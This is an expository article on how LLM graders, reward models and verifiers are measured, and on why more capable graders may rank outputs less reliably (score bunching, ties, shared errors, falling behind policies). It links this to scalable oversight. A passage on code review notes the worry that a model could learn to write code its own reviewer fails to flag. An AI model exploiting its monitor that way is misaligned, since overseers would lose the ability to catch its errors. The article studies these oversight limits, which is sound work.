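# Why model graders may lose discrimination as they become more capable

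## How models grade other models

A model grader is a large language model (LLM) that evaluates the output of another language model, or its own. It may score a single output, choose between two, or pass or fail one. The practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Model graders are cheaper and faster than people, and according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), strong ones in the 2023 work agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks.

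The model being graded is called the policy. The word comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is whatever picks the next action. For a language model, the actions are the words it writes. The term applies whether the grades are used to train the model or only to report results.

### What a grader receives and returns

A model grader receives all its input as text. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, divide a scoring prompt into a task description, the item to be graded (an instruction and the response to it), a rubric that describes what each score means and, optionally, a reference answer with its own score. In their template, the grader writes feedback and then gives a whole-number score from 1 to 5. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it likewise writes a step-by-step analysis before giving a number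 from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Designers choose the scale, and some use one that goes up to 100.

A comparative grader receives one question and two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. Some designs also allow ties and degrees of preference. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, use five verdicts, coded from +2 (A is much better) through 0 (a tie) to −2 (B is much better). Each comparison covers only two responses, so ranking a larger set takes an extra step. Gondara and colleagues compare every pair of responses to a prompt and convert each verdict v into a win probability for A, 1/(1 + e^−v), which is 0.88 for a strong win and 0.5 for a tie. A response's score is its average win probability across its comparisons. A response that wins strongly once, ties once and loses narrowly once therefore scores (0.88 + 0.5 + 0.27)/3,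 or about 0.55.

When comparing two responses, many graders are known to favour whichever comes first, or whichever comes second. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) therefore ask the grader to compare each pair twice, with the order swapped. If the grader picks a different response when the order changes, they count its answer as wrong, on the view that it is guessing.

The simplest format is a verdict of right or wrong. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifier as a function that takes a problem and a response and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject. The verifiers it studies reason in writing before giving a verdict. A developer can also get a continuous score from a yes-or-no question by using the probabilities the model gives to each answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022)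 trained models to say whether an answer has flaws, then calculated the score by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

Any of these formats can be used with or without a reference answer, which makes a large difference to the grader's task. A grader with a reference mostly compares two texts, but a grader without one has to work out what a good answer would be. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends references for factual tasks where the grader's own knowledge may be unreliable, and *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that they raised the accuracy of scoring graders, including frontier models. But someone has to write the reference, which may be impossible for new or very hard work.

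### Ranking systems on benchmarks

Graders are most familiar from benchmarks whose questions have no single short answer, such as *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams. Three open-weight models, each from a different developer, read the case, a reference solution and the candidate's essay, and each returns a score from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. The benchmark uses the median score. Graders differ in severity, meaning how high or low they score on average, and the median prevents one unusually harsh or generous grader from deciding the result.

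GPBam also includes controls to anchor the scale. For each case, the graders mark the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A grader that gave all three similar marks would be of little use, whatever its average.

### Supplying rewards in training

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from a large corpus, which for DeepSeek-V4 was more than 32 trillion tokens (word pieces). Everything after that is post-training, which includes fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, learning from preferences, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes responses, something scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

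A simple program can supply the reward when a task has a checkable answer, such as a sum or a piece of code with tests. No such program exists for an essay or a piece of advice, and the older solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and developers use those preferences to fine-tune a language model, called a reward model, to give any response a numerical score. Tan and colleagues say the distinction between reward models and prompted graders is becoming less clear, since a language model that writes out its judgement can also supply the reward. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists two ways to use a language model for this. The model can label the preferences used to train a separate reward model, or it can score the policy's responses directly.

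The grader often gets more information than the policy. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the policy gets only a question, while the grader also gets a rubric and a source passage to check the response against. That grader's weights stay fixed while the policy changes.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing the conventional reward model with the policy itself for tasks that are hard to verify. The same network writes responses and grades them using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to do both together. The paper argues that the model can therefore use its reasoning ability when grading, which makes the scores robust and requires only a small set of human annotations.

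A grader and a policy share lineage when they are related through a base model, training data, distillation or a developer. The relationship is closest when a model grades itself, but weaker ones are more common. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) separates models that check their own solutions from models that check those of another model in the same family (a large and a small Qwen, say) and from models that check those of a different family. Models from different families can still be related through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Tan and colleagues note that developers have often fine-tuned graders on judgements from strong models such as GPT-4, so two graders from rival companies may both have been trained on the same model's judgements.

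### Helping people supervise

Graders are also meant to help people oversee work they cannot easily check, a problem called scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of it. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. This second problem would remain even if human oversight were unlimited.

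Bowman and colleagues illustrate it with medical advice. A language model has absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with a lot of bad information. They ask whether people with no medical training could get the model to give only sound advice without consulting a doctor or a textbook. In their proposed experimental design, called sandwiching, the non-experts attempt this with whatever help they can get from the untrustworthy model, and experts judge only at the end whether they succeeded.

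Most proposed techniques have a model do part of the checking. In debate, a model argues both sides of a question and a person decides between them. In critique-based methods, a model points out flaws that the person may have missed. In one example from Saunders and colleagues, a model summarised a story about a quiet king as taking place in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should give the setting as a video game, because the king was Minecraft Steve. A person who has read the story can confirm this in seconds, and these methods are based on the hope that criticisms stay easy to confirm even when they are hard to find.

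Code review is the case nearest to everyday use. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a reviewer that reads every proposed code change inside OpenAI and comments on likely bugs, which engineers then fix or ignore. They keep this reviewer separate from the graders that supply rewards when the code-writing model trains. A training grader should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises false alarms, but engineers soon stop reading a reviewer that raises too many. The reviewer and the code-writing model are still the same underlying model, given different tasks. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Trębacz warns that the model might come to write code that its own reviewer fails to flag.

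Trębacz calls the system scalable oversight in practice. *Comprehension Audits*, published a year later, finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. The two claims are probably compatible if "protocols" covers methods like debate but not an ordinary reviewer.

### Why better models should make better graders

"More capable" can mean that a grader is larger, newer, further post-trained, or allowed to reason for longer before it answers. All of these tend to raise the share of problems a model can solve, and the usual argument for capable graders is based on this. When a grader sees a maths problem and a proposed answer but no reference answer, it can check the proposed answer against its own if it can solve the problem. Otherwise, it has to judge the answer by how it reads.

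Tan and colleagues built their benchmark on the assumption that a model which struggles to answer a question will also struggle to tell right answers to it from wrong ones. According to Zhou and colleagues, the common practice of using the strongest available model as the verifier rests on the same assumption, and several groups had already reported that solving and grading ability are correlated. More recently, *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found that models which write better proofs also tend to be better at rejecting invalid ones, though proof-writing ability was only weakly linked to overall verification scores.

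A further reason for optimism is that checking is often easier than solving. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, for example, but multiplying them to check the answer is easy. Something similar seems to hold for less tidy work. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that models judged the steps of their own mathematical solutions correctly more often than they had produced correct steps. If so, a grader somewhat weaker than the policy could still catch its mistakes, and an equally strong grader should be more than capable of it. But Zhou and colleagues infer from the same asymmetry that paying for the strongest solver may be a waste if checking is a separate skill.

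All of this concerns correctness, which is only part of what graders assess. Tan and colleagues hold that a grader should first check whether a response follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and only then consider style. If the question asks for the capital of Spain, "1+1=2" is true but worse than "Barcelona", which is wrong but attempts an answer. Being able to solve the problem helps a grader judge correctness, but doesn't ensure that it will apply the tests in that order.

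### The opposing claim

The opposing claim is that discrimination can decline as graders become more capable. Discrimination is roughly how reliably a grader ranks a better output above a worse one. The claim has several versions, and evidence for one may not support the others.

- Stronger graders bunch their scores. When nearly every output gets a 9 or a 10, the scores say little about which is best. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which deals with research-level mathematics, two Qwen3 graders put most of their scores near the top of a ten-point scale, and the larger one did so more heavily.

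- Stronger graders favour fluent or familiar text. A language model learns, before anything else, which text is likely, and a better model has a sharper sense of it. The worry is that such a grader mistakes likely for good. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites work in which graders recognised and preferred their own writing, and later work that traced the preference to how familiar the text was, whoever had written it.

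- Stronger graders share the policy's errors. If capable models converge on the same wrong answers, a grader that solves the problem for itself will arrive at the policy's mistake and confirm it, so the very ability that was supposed to help does the damage. Common lineage could make this worse. Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to answer and to criticise, and expected the critic to know about any mistake the answerer knew about. By the same reasoning, a mistake that the answerer doesn't know about is one the critic is likely to miss.

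- Graders fall behind policies that improve as fast as they do. This version allows that graders get better on any fixed set of outputs. But the outputs don't stay fixed, and Zhou and colleagues report that stronger models make errors that are harder to detect. A grader could then improve every year on last year's mistakes and catch a shrinking share of the current ones. Trębacz and colleagues expect their reviewer and their code-writing model to gain raw intelligence in parallel, and say there is no clean way to measure directly whether the reviewer keeps its advantage. They compare how often its comments lead to action on code by people and on code by the model.

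## What it means for a grader to discriminate

Take a better output and a worse one at random, and have a grader score both. Discrimination is the probability that the better output gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

AUC = P(better output scores higher) + ½ × P(tie)

A grader that always ranks the better output first has an AUC (area under the curve) of 1, and a grader that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means the grader tends to prefer the worse output. The curve is explained below, with yes-or-no verdicts. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter whether a grader is harsh or generous, or whether it uses the whole scale or a small part of it.

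### A worked example

Suppose a grader gives five good outputs 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9, and five bad ones 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. There are 25 ways to pair a good output with a bad one. The good output scores higher in 24 pairs and ties in one (6 against 6). A tie counts as half, so the AUC is 24.5/25, or 0.98.

Now suppose the grader reports 8 + score/10 instead. The good outputs get 8.6 to 8.9 and the bad ones 8.2 to 8.6. The average rises from 5.7 to 8.57, and all ten scores are compressed into a range of 0.7 points. But every pair keeps its order, so the AUC is still 0.98.

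But many graders report whole numbers. With halves rounded up, all five good outputs get a 9, as do two of the bad ones (8.5 and 8.6). The other three get an 8. The good output now scores higher in 15 of the 25 pairs and ties in 10, so the AUC is (15 + 5)/25, or 0.80, and the tie rate has risen from 4% to 40%. The compression did no harm until rounding made the reported scale too coarse to show the remaining differences, which is a loss of resolution.

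The same example shows why pairwise accuracy should be reported with the tie rate. If t is the share of pairs that tie, and p is the grader's accuracy on the rest, then AUC = (1 − t)p + t/2. The rounded grader never scores a bad output above a good one, so dropping the ties and reporting only p would give it 100% accuracy.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chat prompts from 0 to 100, and compared its scores with stored reference scores. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the available values, and two answers to the same prompt tied 66.5% of the time. When it gave two answers different scores, it agreed with the reference on which was better 67.6% of the time. With ties counted as half correct, agreement fell to 55.2%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

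Landesberg then showed the same model pairs of answers and asked which was better. On 7,000 pairs (500 of them deliberately easy), the tie rate fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and agreement with the reference, counting ties as half, rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. In 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5 had given both answers the same score although the reference preferred one. When asked to choose between them, it nearly always did, with 78.5% accuracy. The model could therefore distinguish many of the answers that it had scored equally.

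### Yes-or-no verdicts

A verifier that only accepts or rejects has two possible scores, so it ties often. Let T be the true acceptance rate, the share of right outputs that it accepts, and F the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. For a random right output and a random wrong one, the right output wins with probability T(1 − F). They tie when the verifier accepts both or rejects both, which has probability TF + (1 − T)(1 − F). Adding half the ties to the wins gives

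AUC = ½ + (T − F)/2

so for verdicts, discrimination comes down to T − F. A verifier that accepts everything has T = F = 1 and an AUC of 0.5, however many right outputs it lets through.

The difference T − F is called Youden's J, an old measure from medical testing. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that developers should choose graders by J or by balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of T and 1 − F, which equals the AUC above. Ordinary accuracy depends on the mix of outputs. In one of their cases, 8.3% of responses broke a safety policy. One grader caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while another caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second has higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) because harmless responses are far more common, but its J is lower (0.49 against 0.61). A grader that flagged nothing would have an accuracy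 of 0.917, higher than either.

A grader's verdicts also depend on its pass mark. For the original ten scores, a pass mark of 6 accepts all five good outputs and one bad one, so T − F is 0.8. A pass mark of 7 accepts four good outputs and no bad ones, and T − F is again 0.8. The stricter mark makes the grader accept fewer outputs without changing its discrimination. At 9 it accepts only one good output and T − F drops to 0.2, so a badly placed pass mark can lose most of the discrimination in the scores. Plotting T against F for every possible pass mark gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is the AUC of the scores themselves, which is 0.98 here.

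Psychologists make the same distinction when they study people's judgements. *Deception detection*, a study of how well older and younger adults spot liars, is typical. It uses signal detection analysis to give each rater one number, d′, for the ability to tell liars from truth-tellers, and another, C, for the general readiness to call people liars.

### Severity, calibration and agreement

Researchers who study human raters had names for most of these problems long before language models graded essays. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* lists the four that have received the most attention. Some raters are severe and others lenient. Some show a halo effect, where a good general impression (from neat prose, say) raises the marks for unrelated qualities. Others show central tendency, avoiding the ends of the scale, or restriction of range, using only a small part of it. Restriction of range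 is the human version of score compression. Jin and Eckes (2022) compared ways of detecting central tendency in simulated data and found that simply measuring the spread of a rater's scores was one of the better methods.

Severity is the easiest of these to model. *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects* describes the facets model, in which each rater has a single severity number that makes high marks less likely for everyone by the same amount. This model cannot represent an erratic rater. *Empirical comparison of item response theory models with rater's parameters* describes a richer model, in which a rater's marks scatter around an ideal rating. One parameter shifts the centre of the scatter (severity) and another sets its width (consistency).

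Width seems to matter more in practice, at least for essays. *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability* (Zupanc and Štrumbelj, 2018) fitted a model of this kind to five years of large-scale essay marking. The median effect of the rater on a grade was 2 points on a 50-point scale, and one essay in ten would have received a score at least 5 points away from its actual quality. Most of this error came from unreliability, and little came from raters being biased in one direction. Erratic markers are also harder to notice and correct for than harsh ones.

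Calibration is another property. A grader is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers to which it gives an 80% chance of being right are right. If half of all answers are right and a grader gives every answer a 50% chance, it is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5. A grader can also discriminate well and be badly calibrated. The grader that reported 8 + score/10 ranks outputs almost perfectly, but its 8.5 for a bad output is far too high as an absolute mark. Calibration matters when someone acts on the number itself, for instance by sending every answer below 70% to a human, but not when they only need to choose the best of several answers.

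Most studies validate a grader by measuring its agreement with people, but agreement is evidence of discrimination only if the people were right. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, a review of nursing appraisals, cites a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed well with each other yet showed leniency and halo effects. The review warns that high agreement may come from a shared bias. A model trained on human preferences could easily acquire the same bias, which would then raise its measured agreement with people.

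Agreement with labels can also measure a grader's improvement only up to a point. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares graders with human annotators using kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. On one dataset the best grader reached 0.753 and people reached 0.920, so there was room to improve. On another the best grader reached 0.620 and people only 0.562. Once a grader agrees with the labels more than people do, a higher kappa could reflect better judgement or closer imitation of any noise and bias in the labels, and kappa alone can't show which.

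### Which pairs to compare

AUC depends on both the grader and the outputs being graded, so it can change a lot when the outputs change, even if the grader stays the same. When Landesberg's GPT-5 grader compared pairs directly, its accuracy rose from 66.3% on pairs with close reference scores to 94.1% on pairs whose scores were far apart.

A pair may also come from one prompt or from two. A grader that gives 9 to every answer to an easy question and 4 to every answer to a hard one will look quite good across all answers, because answers to easy questions are more often right. But it cannot choose between two answers to the same question. Landesberg found a milder version of this in GPT-5, whose scores had a correlation with the reference of 0.47 over all answers and 0.27 within prompts. About three quarters of the variation in its scores was between prompts. Choosing the top-scoring answer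 of four gained only 21% of what a perfect choice would have gained over a random one. Developers who want to pick the best answer, or to reward one answer over another in training, need the within-prompt figure.

A single AUC can also average over parts of the scale where a grader discriminates well and parts where it discriminates poorly. Older models of human raters assumed that a rater separates every pair of adjacent score levels equally well. *A Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Rater Scoring* (DeCarlo and Zhou, 2020) drops that assumption. A grader might be excellent at telling a hopeless answer from a passable one but unable to tell a good answer from a very good one. Its AUC would then fall as policies improved and the hopeless answers disappeared, even if the grader stayed the same.

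### A model of what can go wrong

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, put most of this into one formula, which they used to classify what happened when newer versions of three open-weight models replaced older ones as graders of research proposals. A grader's score for an output x is

s(x) = g(w·z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is a list of assessments of the output on separate criteria, such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, b is a constant, and g is an increasing function that turns the total into a reported score.

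If only b changes, every total moves by the same amount, so the grader becomes more severe or more lenient but the order of the outputs stays the same. Recalibration corrects this by scoring a few outputs with both graders, working out the conversion, and applying it to the rest. Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant changes the scale but not the order, and recalibration corrects that too.

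If the weights change relative to one another, the order of outputs can change. Suppose one proposal has 9 for soundness and 2 for novelty, and another has 6 and 9. A grader that weights soundness at 0.7 and novelty at 0.3 gives both of them 6.9. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the first gets 4.8 and the second 7.8. Recalibration can't help because no conversion formula can turn 6.9 into both 4.8 and 7.8, so Zhang and Yang advise scoring everything again with the new grader. Recalibration also can't fix a grader whose weights were bad to begin with, since a formula that preserves order preserves a bad order too. A change of order improves discrimination if the new weights are closer to the right ones.

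If g is nearly flat over the range where the outputs lie, the scores bunch together. Zhang and Yang class this as a loss of resolution that recalibration cannot repair, and advise against using the grader at all. Their formula doesn't strictly imply this, because they also assume that g always increases, and an increasing function keeps every pair in order, however flat it is. In the 8 + score/10 example, multiplying by ten restores the original gaps. Rounding can't be undone this way, because once an 8.5 and an 8.9 have both become a 9, no formula can separate them. A flat g is dangerous because graders report on coarse scales, so a developer who sees compressed scores should ask for finer scores or direct comparisons before giving up on the grader.

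Zhang and Yang say that the formula is a simplification. Nobody observes z(x), and two versions of a model may differ in how they read an output as well as in how they weight it. A halo effect would be a fault in the reading, because fluent writing would raise the assessment of soundness before any weighting.

### Three hard cases

If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are equally good answers, and a perfect grader should give them the same score. If a benchmark labels one of them as better, perhaps because an annotator had to pick one, the perfect grader gets half a point for its tie, which is what a guesser gets on average. AUC should therefore cover only pairs that differ in quality, and it is undefined if there are none. A tie is a fault only when the outputs differ in quality. Landesberg's reference scores are tied on 16.1% of pairs, so some of GPT-5's ties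 were presumably correct.

Graders need a separate test for equally good outputs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 questions with several valid answers. A grader does well if it scores every valid answer above every invalid one and the gap between valid and invalid answers is larger than the spread among the valid ones. In training, a large spread among valid answers would push the policy towards some of them for no reason. The reward model with the best average over the whole benchmark, at 84.1, scored 81.2 on these questions, while a grader built on a larger Llama model averaged 80.5 overall but scored 90.6 on them.

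*A grader that judges individual answers poorly can still rank systems correctly.* Benchmarks usually compare systems by averaging many scores, which can compensate for a weak grader. Suppose a verifier accepts 55% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, for an AUC of 0.55. If one system is right 80% of the time and another 60%, the verifier will pass 53% of the first system's answers and 51% of the second's. Collot and colleagues show that, in general, a grader multiplies the true gap between two systems by T − F, where T is the share of right answers it accepts and F is the share of wrong ones. Here the gap shrinks from 20 points to 2. The order stays the same, but it takes about 5,000 answers from each system before the gap is twice its standard error, compared with 40 for a perfect grader.

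This works only if the verifier makes the same mistakes at the same rate on both systems. If it accepts wrong answers more readily from one of them, more data can make a wrong ranking look more certain. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni et al., 2024) tested 48 graders on answers from 63 systems and found that the better graders of single answers were not always better at ranking systems. A reward model with 8 billion parameters matched the human ranking about as well as a Llama model with 405 billion. Where people preferred the stronger of two systems about 80% of the time, the Llama model tended to favor it more than 90% of the time. This exaggeration is a calibration failure, but it doesn't change the order of the systems.

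*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that, given enough questions, a grader that beats chance and treats all systems alike will rank them correctly on a two-level scale, but may not on a scale with three or more levels. Suppose a grader correctly gives bad answers a 1 and excellent answers a 3, but also gives most middling answers a 1, so that answers worth 2 average 1.2. A system that always produces middling answers then gets 1.2, although its true average is 2. A system with 60% bad answers and 40% excellent ones gets its true average of 1.8, so the grader ranks it first even though it is the worse system.

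So discrimination between answers doesn't guarantee discrimination between systems, or vice versa. Training and best-of-several selection depend on discrimination between answers. From here on, "discrimination" means discrimination between answers unless otherwise noted.

*Correct criticism with a nearly constant score.* Mistral-Small 3.2, one of Zhang and Yang's graders, gave 93% of proposals the same score, so by the definition above its scores hardly discriminate. But when Zhang and Yang asked it for a list of defects and no score, the number of defects it listed separated flawed proposals from clean ones. A score computed from those lists would discriminate better. AUC describes a particular output of a grader, and that output can leave out information that another output contains. A training algorithm that uses only the score gets almost no information from this grader, though a person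 who reads the list may learn a good deal.

### Senses of "more capable"

The four senses of "more capable" differ in how much they change at once, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

- Size. Yang and colleagues compare Qwen3 graders with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, which is close to changing one thing at a time.
- Release date. A newer version usually bundles changes to the data, the training and sometimes the size. Yang and colleagues also follow MiniMax's releases from M2 to M2.7, and make no claim about which internal change caused what.
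- Post-training. This can include training on grading itself. Malik and colleagues found that different post-trained versions of a model, even within one family, made reward models with different strengths.
- Reasoning effort. The weights stay the same, and a developer can change the effort from one call to the next.

None of these is the ability to grade, because if "more capable" meant "better at grading", the claim that more capable graders discriminate worse would be false by definition. Yang and colleagues come close to defining it that way. They report that more capable graders are less affected by the order of the two answers (a correlation of −0.957 over eight graders), but they measure capability by accuracy on LLMBar, a set of adversarial grading problems. Their result shows that graders that are good at one part of grading also tend to be good at another. It doesn't show whether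 larger or newer models are better graders.

### Three comparisons

People who say that graders are getting better or worse may have any of three comparisons in mind.

They may be comparing a more capable grader with a less capable one on the same outputs, which isolates the effect of the grader. Most of the experiments on size and release date make this comparison. The result can still depend on which outputs are graded. Yang and colleagues found that increasing the grader's size from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters raised accuracy on LLMBar from 0.463 to 0.678, but accuracy on PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, fell from 0.779 to 0.769.

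People who say a grader has lost discrimination may be comparing how well the same grader judges outputs from a weaker policy and a stronger one. Since the grader hasn't changed, any decline comes from the outputs being harder to judge.

Or they may be comparing an old grader on an old policy's outputs with a new grader on a new policy's outputs. This is the comparison that matters to a laboratory that upgrades both, and it combines the other two. Suppose an old grader is right about 80% of pairs from an old policy and 70% of pairs from a new one, and its replacement is right about 76% of the new pairs. The new grader is 6 points better than the old one on the new pairs, but the laboratory's grading accuracy has fallen by 4 points, so it is true both that graders have improved and that they are falling behind.

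Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) set this out formally in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained some graders on answers from weaker, mostly older models and others on answers from stronger models, then tested both kinds on both sets. Their FutureProof metric is the change in a weak-trained grader's accuracy when it moves from weak to strong answers (−10 points in the example above). RefreshAdvantage is the accuracy gained on strong answers by retraining on strong answers (+6 points). The two add up to the combined change. The retrained graders had the same base model and size as before, so RefreshAdvantage measures the benefit of current training data, not the benefit of using a larger grader.

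Each comparison needs outputs whose quality is known independently of the grader, because the scores alone can have several explanations. If a new grader gives the same outputs lower scores, it may be more severe, or it may have detected real faults. If an unchanged grader gives all of a new policy's outputs 9s, it may be compressing its scores, or the policy may have become uniformly good. When both the grader and the policy change, any of these explanations is possible.

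There are a few ways to get outputs of known quality, each with a weakness. Singh and colleagues used mathematics and multiple-choice questions with definite answers, and paired one right and one wrong answer from the same model, so that half the answers were right for every policy. But a question can supply such a pair only if the model sometimes gets it right and sometimes wrong. Pairs from stronger models therefore probably come from harder questions, and part of any decline in discrimination may be due to the questions. Zhang and Yang included a small set of proposals chosen in advance as clean or flawed, and for a second test used working code and versions of it with a known bug. Planted bugs are certain to be there, but they may be easier to find than the ones a strong policy makes itself. Where neither method is possible, developers use other models to supply labels. For part of RewardBench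 2, Malik and colleagues had two models judge each response's accuracy and kept only the cases where they agreed, with spot checks by people. If the two models make the same mistakes, some of the labels will be wrong, and a grader that shares those mistakes will get credit for them.

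## Do more capable graders bunch their scores?

A language model writes a score the same way it writes a word. It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a decoding rule picks the next token. If the prompt asks for a whole number from 1 to 9, most of the probability should fall on those nine numerals.

Suppose a grader reads one answer and gives 7 a probability of 0.15, 8 a probability of 0.55 and 9 a probability of 0.30. For a second answer, the probabilities are 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, so the grader reports an 8 for both answers. But its probabilities still separate them, with an average score of 8.15 for the first answer and 7.70 for the second.

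### How a score loses detail

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much information greedy decoding loses by keeping only a grader's most probable score. They had GPT-4o and three smaller models score responses from RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is marked as better. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 17% of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B's tied on 35%. On those tied pairs, the response with the higher probability-weighted average score was the one marked as better 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama.

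A coarse scale makes ties more likely, but a finer one helps only if the grader uses the extra values. When Wang and colleagues moved to a scale of 1 to 99, Llama's ties under greedy decoding fell to 24%, but GPT-4o's rose slightly, to 20%. When they instead took GPT-4o's average score, weighted by its probabilities, and rounded it to the nearest whole number, it tied on 16% of pairs with the nine-point scale and 3% with the 99-point scale. GPT-4o's probabilities had enough detail for the finer scale, but greedy decoding discarded that detail.

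A grader's probability distribution over scores also narrows when it writes its reasoning first. Once it has written that an answer is clear and mostly correct, the score is nearly settled, even if another run would have produced a different assessment. When Wang and colleagues asked for a brief explanation before the score, the typical standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution for a single response fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3. The accuracy of average scores fell much less for GPT-4o, the more capable grader (88.0% to 87.4%), than for Llama (79.3% to 72.7%). These were short explanations by models from 2024, and the results may not apply to models that reason for thousands of tokens.

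Score compression happens when a grader's distributions for different answers concentrate on the same score. A narrow distribution for each answer doesn't imply compression. A grader that is certain a good answer deserves a 9 and a bad one a 3 has very narrow distributions, but it still clearly separates the two answers.

### Before and after post-training

Earlier work had found that post-training makes a model's writing less varied. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether it also makes its scores less varied. They compared the base and post-trained versions of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Gemma, Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen2). The models scored translations in seven language pairs and grammar corrections in three datasets from 0 to 9, with no written reasoning. Each final score was the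 average of ten samples.

Sato and colleagues measured bunching by kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and large when most scores sit in a sharp peak with a few far away. They measured grading quality by correlation with human scores. Their most extreme case was Gemma on English-to-German translations, where post-training raised the kurtosis from 0.27 to 128.17 and cut the correlation from 0.33 to 0.08. Mistral's kurtosis on the same translations rose from 0.41 to 52.92, but its correlation improved from 0.11 to 0.20. When Llama scored Romanian-to-English translations, post-training lowered the kurtosis from 0.56 to −1.45 and raised the correlation from 0.57 to 0.77.

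Kurtosis rose in 15 of the 28 translation comparisons and in all 12 grammar comparisons. Correlation with humans rose in 24 of the 28 and 8 of the 12. The four translation comparisons where correlation fell were all Gemma's, on the four language pairs where its post-trained scores were most sharply peaked. Across both tasks, correlation rose in all 13 comparisons where kurtosis fell and in 19 of the 27 where kurtosis rose. Bunching therefore seems to lower correlation with humans, but post-training usually raised it overall. Sato and colleagues agree and recommend post-trained models as graders despite the bunching.

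The base models' wider spread is weak evidence that they are better graders. They follow instructions poorly, and some of their scores were probably close to random. On one set of Japanese grammar corrections, the base Mistral model's scores had a kurtosis of 0.08, close to a normal distribution's 0, but their correlation with human scores was 0.03.

Sato and colleagues also report that kurtosis and correlation with humans were negatively correlated, at −0.60. This correlation may overstate the harm that bunching does. The human scores for English-to-German translations had the highest kurtosis of any language pair, so those translations may have been similar in quality. That similarity would make even a faultless grader's scores bunch, and would make a high correlation with humans harder to reach.

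### Larger graders

The histograms in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* show the clearest case of a larger grader bunching its scores more. Each problem came with ten solutions, five right and five wrong, so a good grader should have used both ends of the ten-point scale. But Qwen3-30B's scores clustered near 10, and Qwen3-235B's did so even more. Two models from another developer, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, used most of the scale with the same prompt. All four models wrote long reasoning before scoring (roughly 3,000 to 12,000 tokens per score), so neither size nor long reasoning was enough to cause the bunching.

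The larger Qwen model also discriminated better, with an AUC of 0.695 compared with 0.658 for the smaller one. The larger GPT-OSS model led by less, 0.714 to 0.690. The grader with the most compressed scores could still beat the smaller model in its family because each solution's score was an average over 64 separate calls. A solution that gets a 10 in 60 of those calls ranks above one that gets a 10 in 50 of them. With a single call, both would probably get a 10, and much of this information would be lost.

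Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) tested single calls in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*. They asked 12 graders to score pairs of responses to 5,000 chat prompts, one response at a time, and compared the scores with GPT-4's preferences. Three model families included both a smaller and a larger grader. Their tie rates on the ten-point scale are below, along with the share of pairs in the right order, counting a tie as half.

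| Grader | Pairs tied | Agreement with GPT-4, ties as half |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 23% | 0.54 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 0.75 |
| Selene 8B | 45% | 0.53 |
| Selene 70B | 34% | 0.73 |
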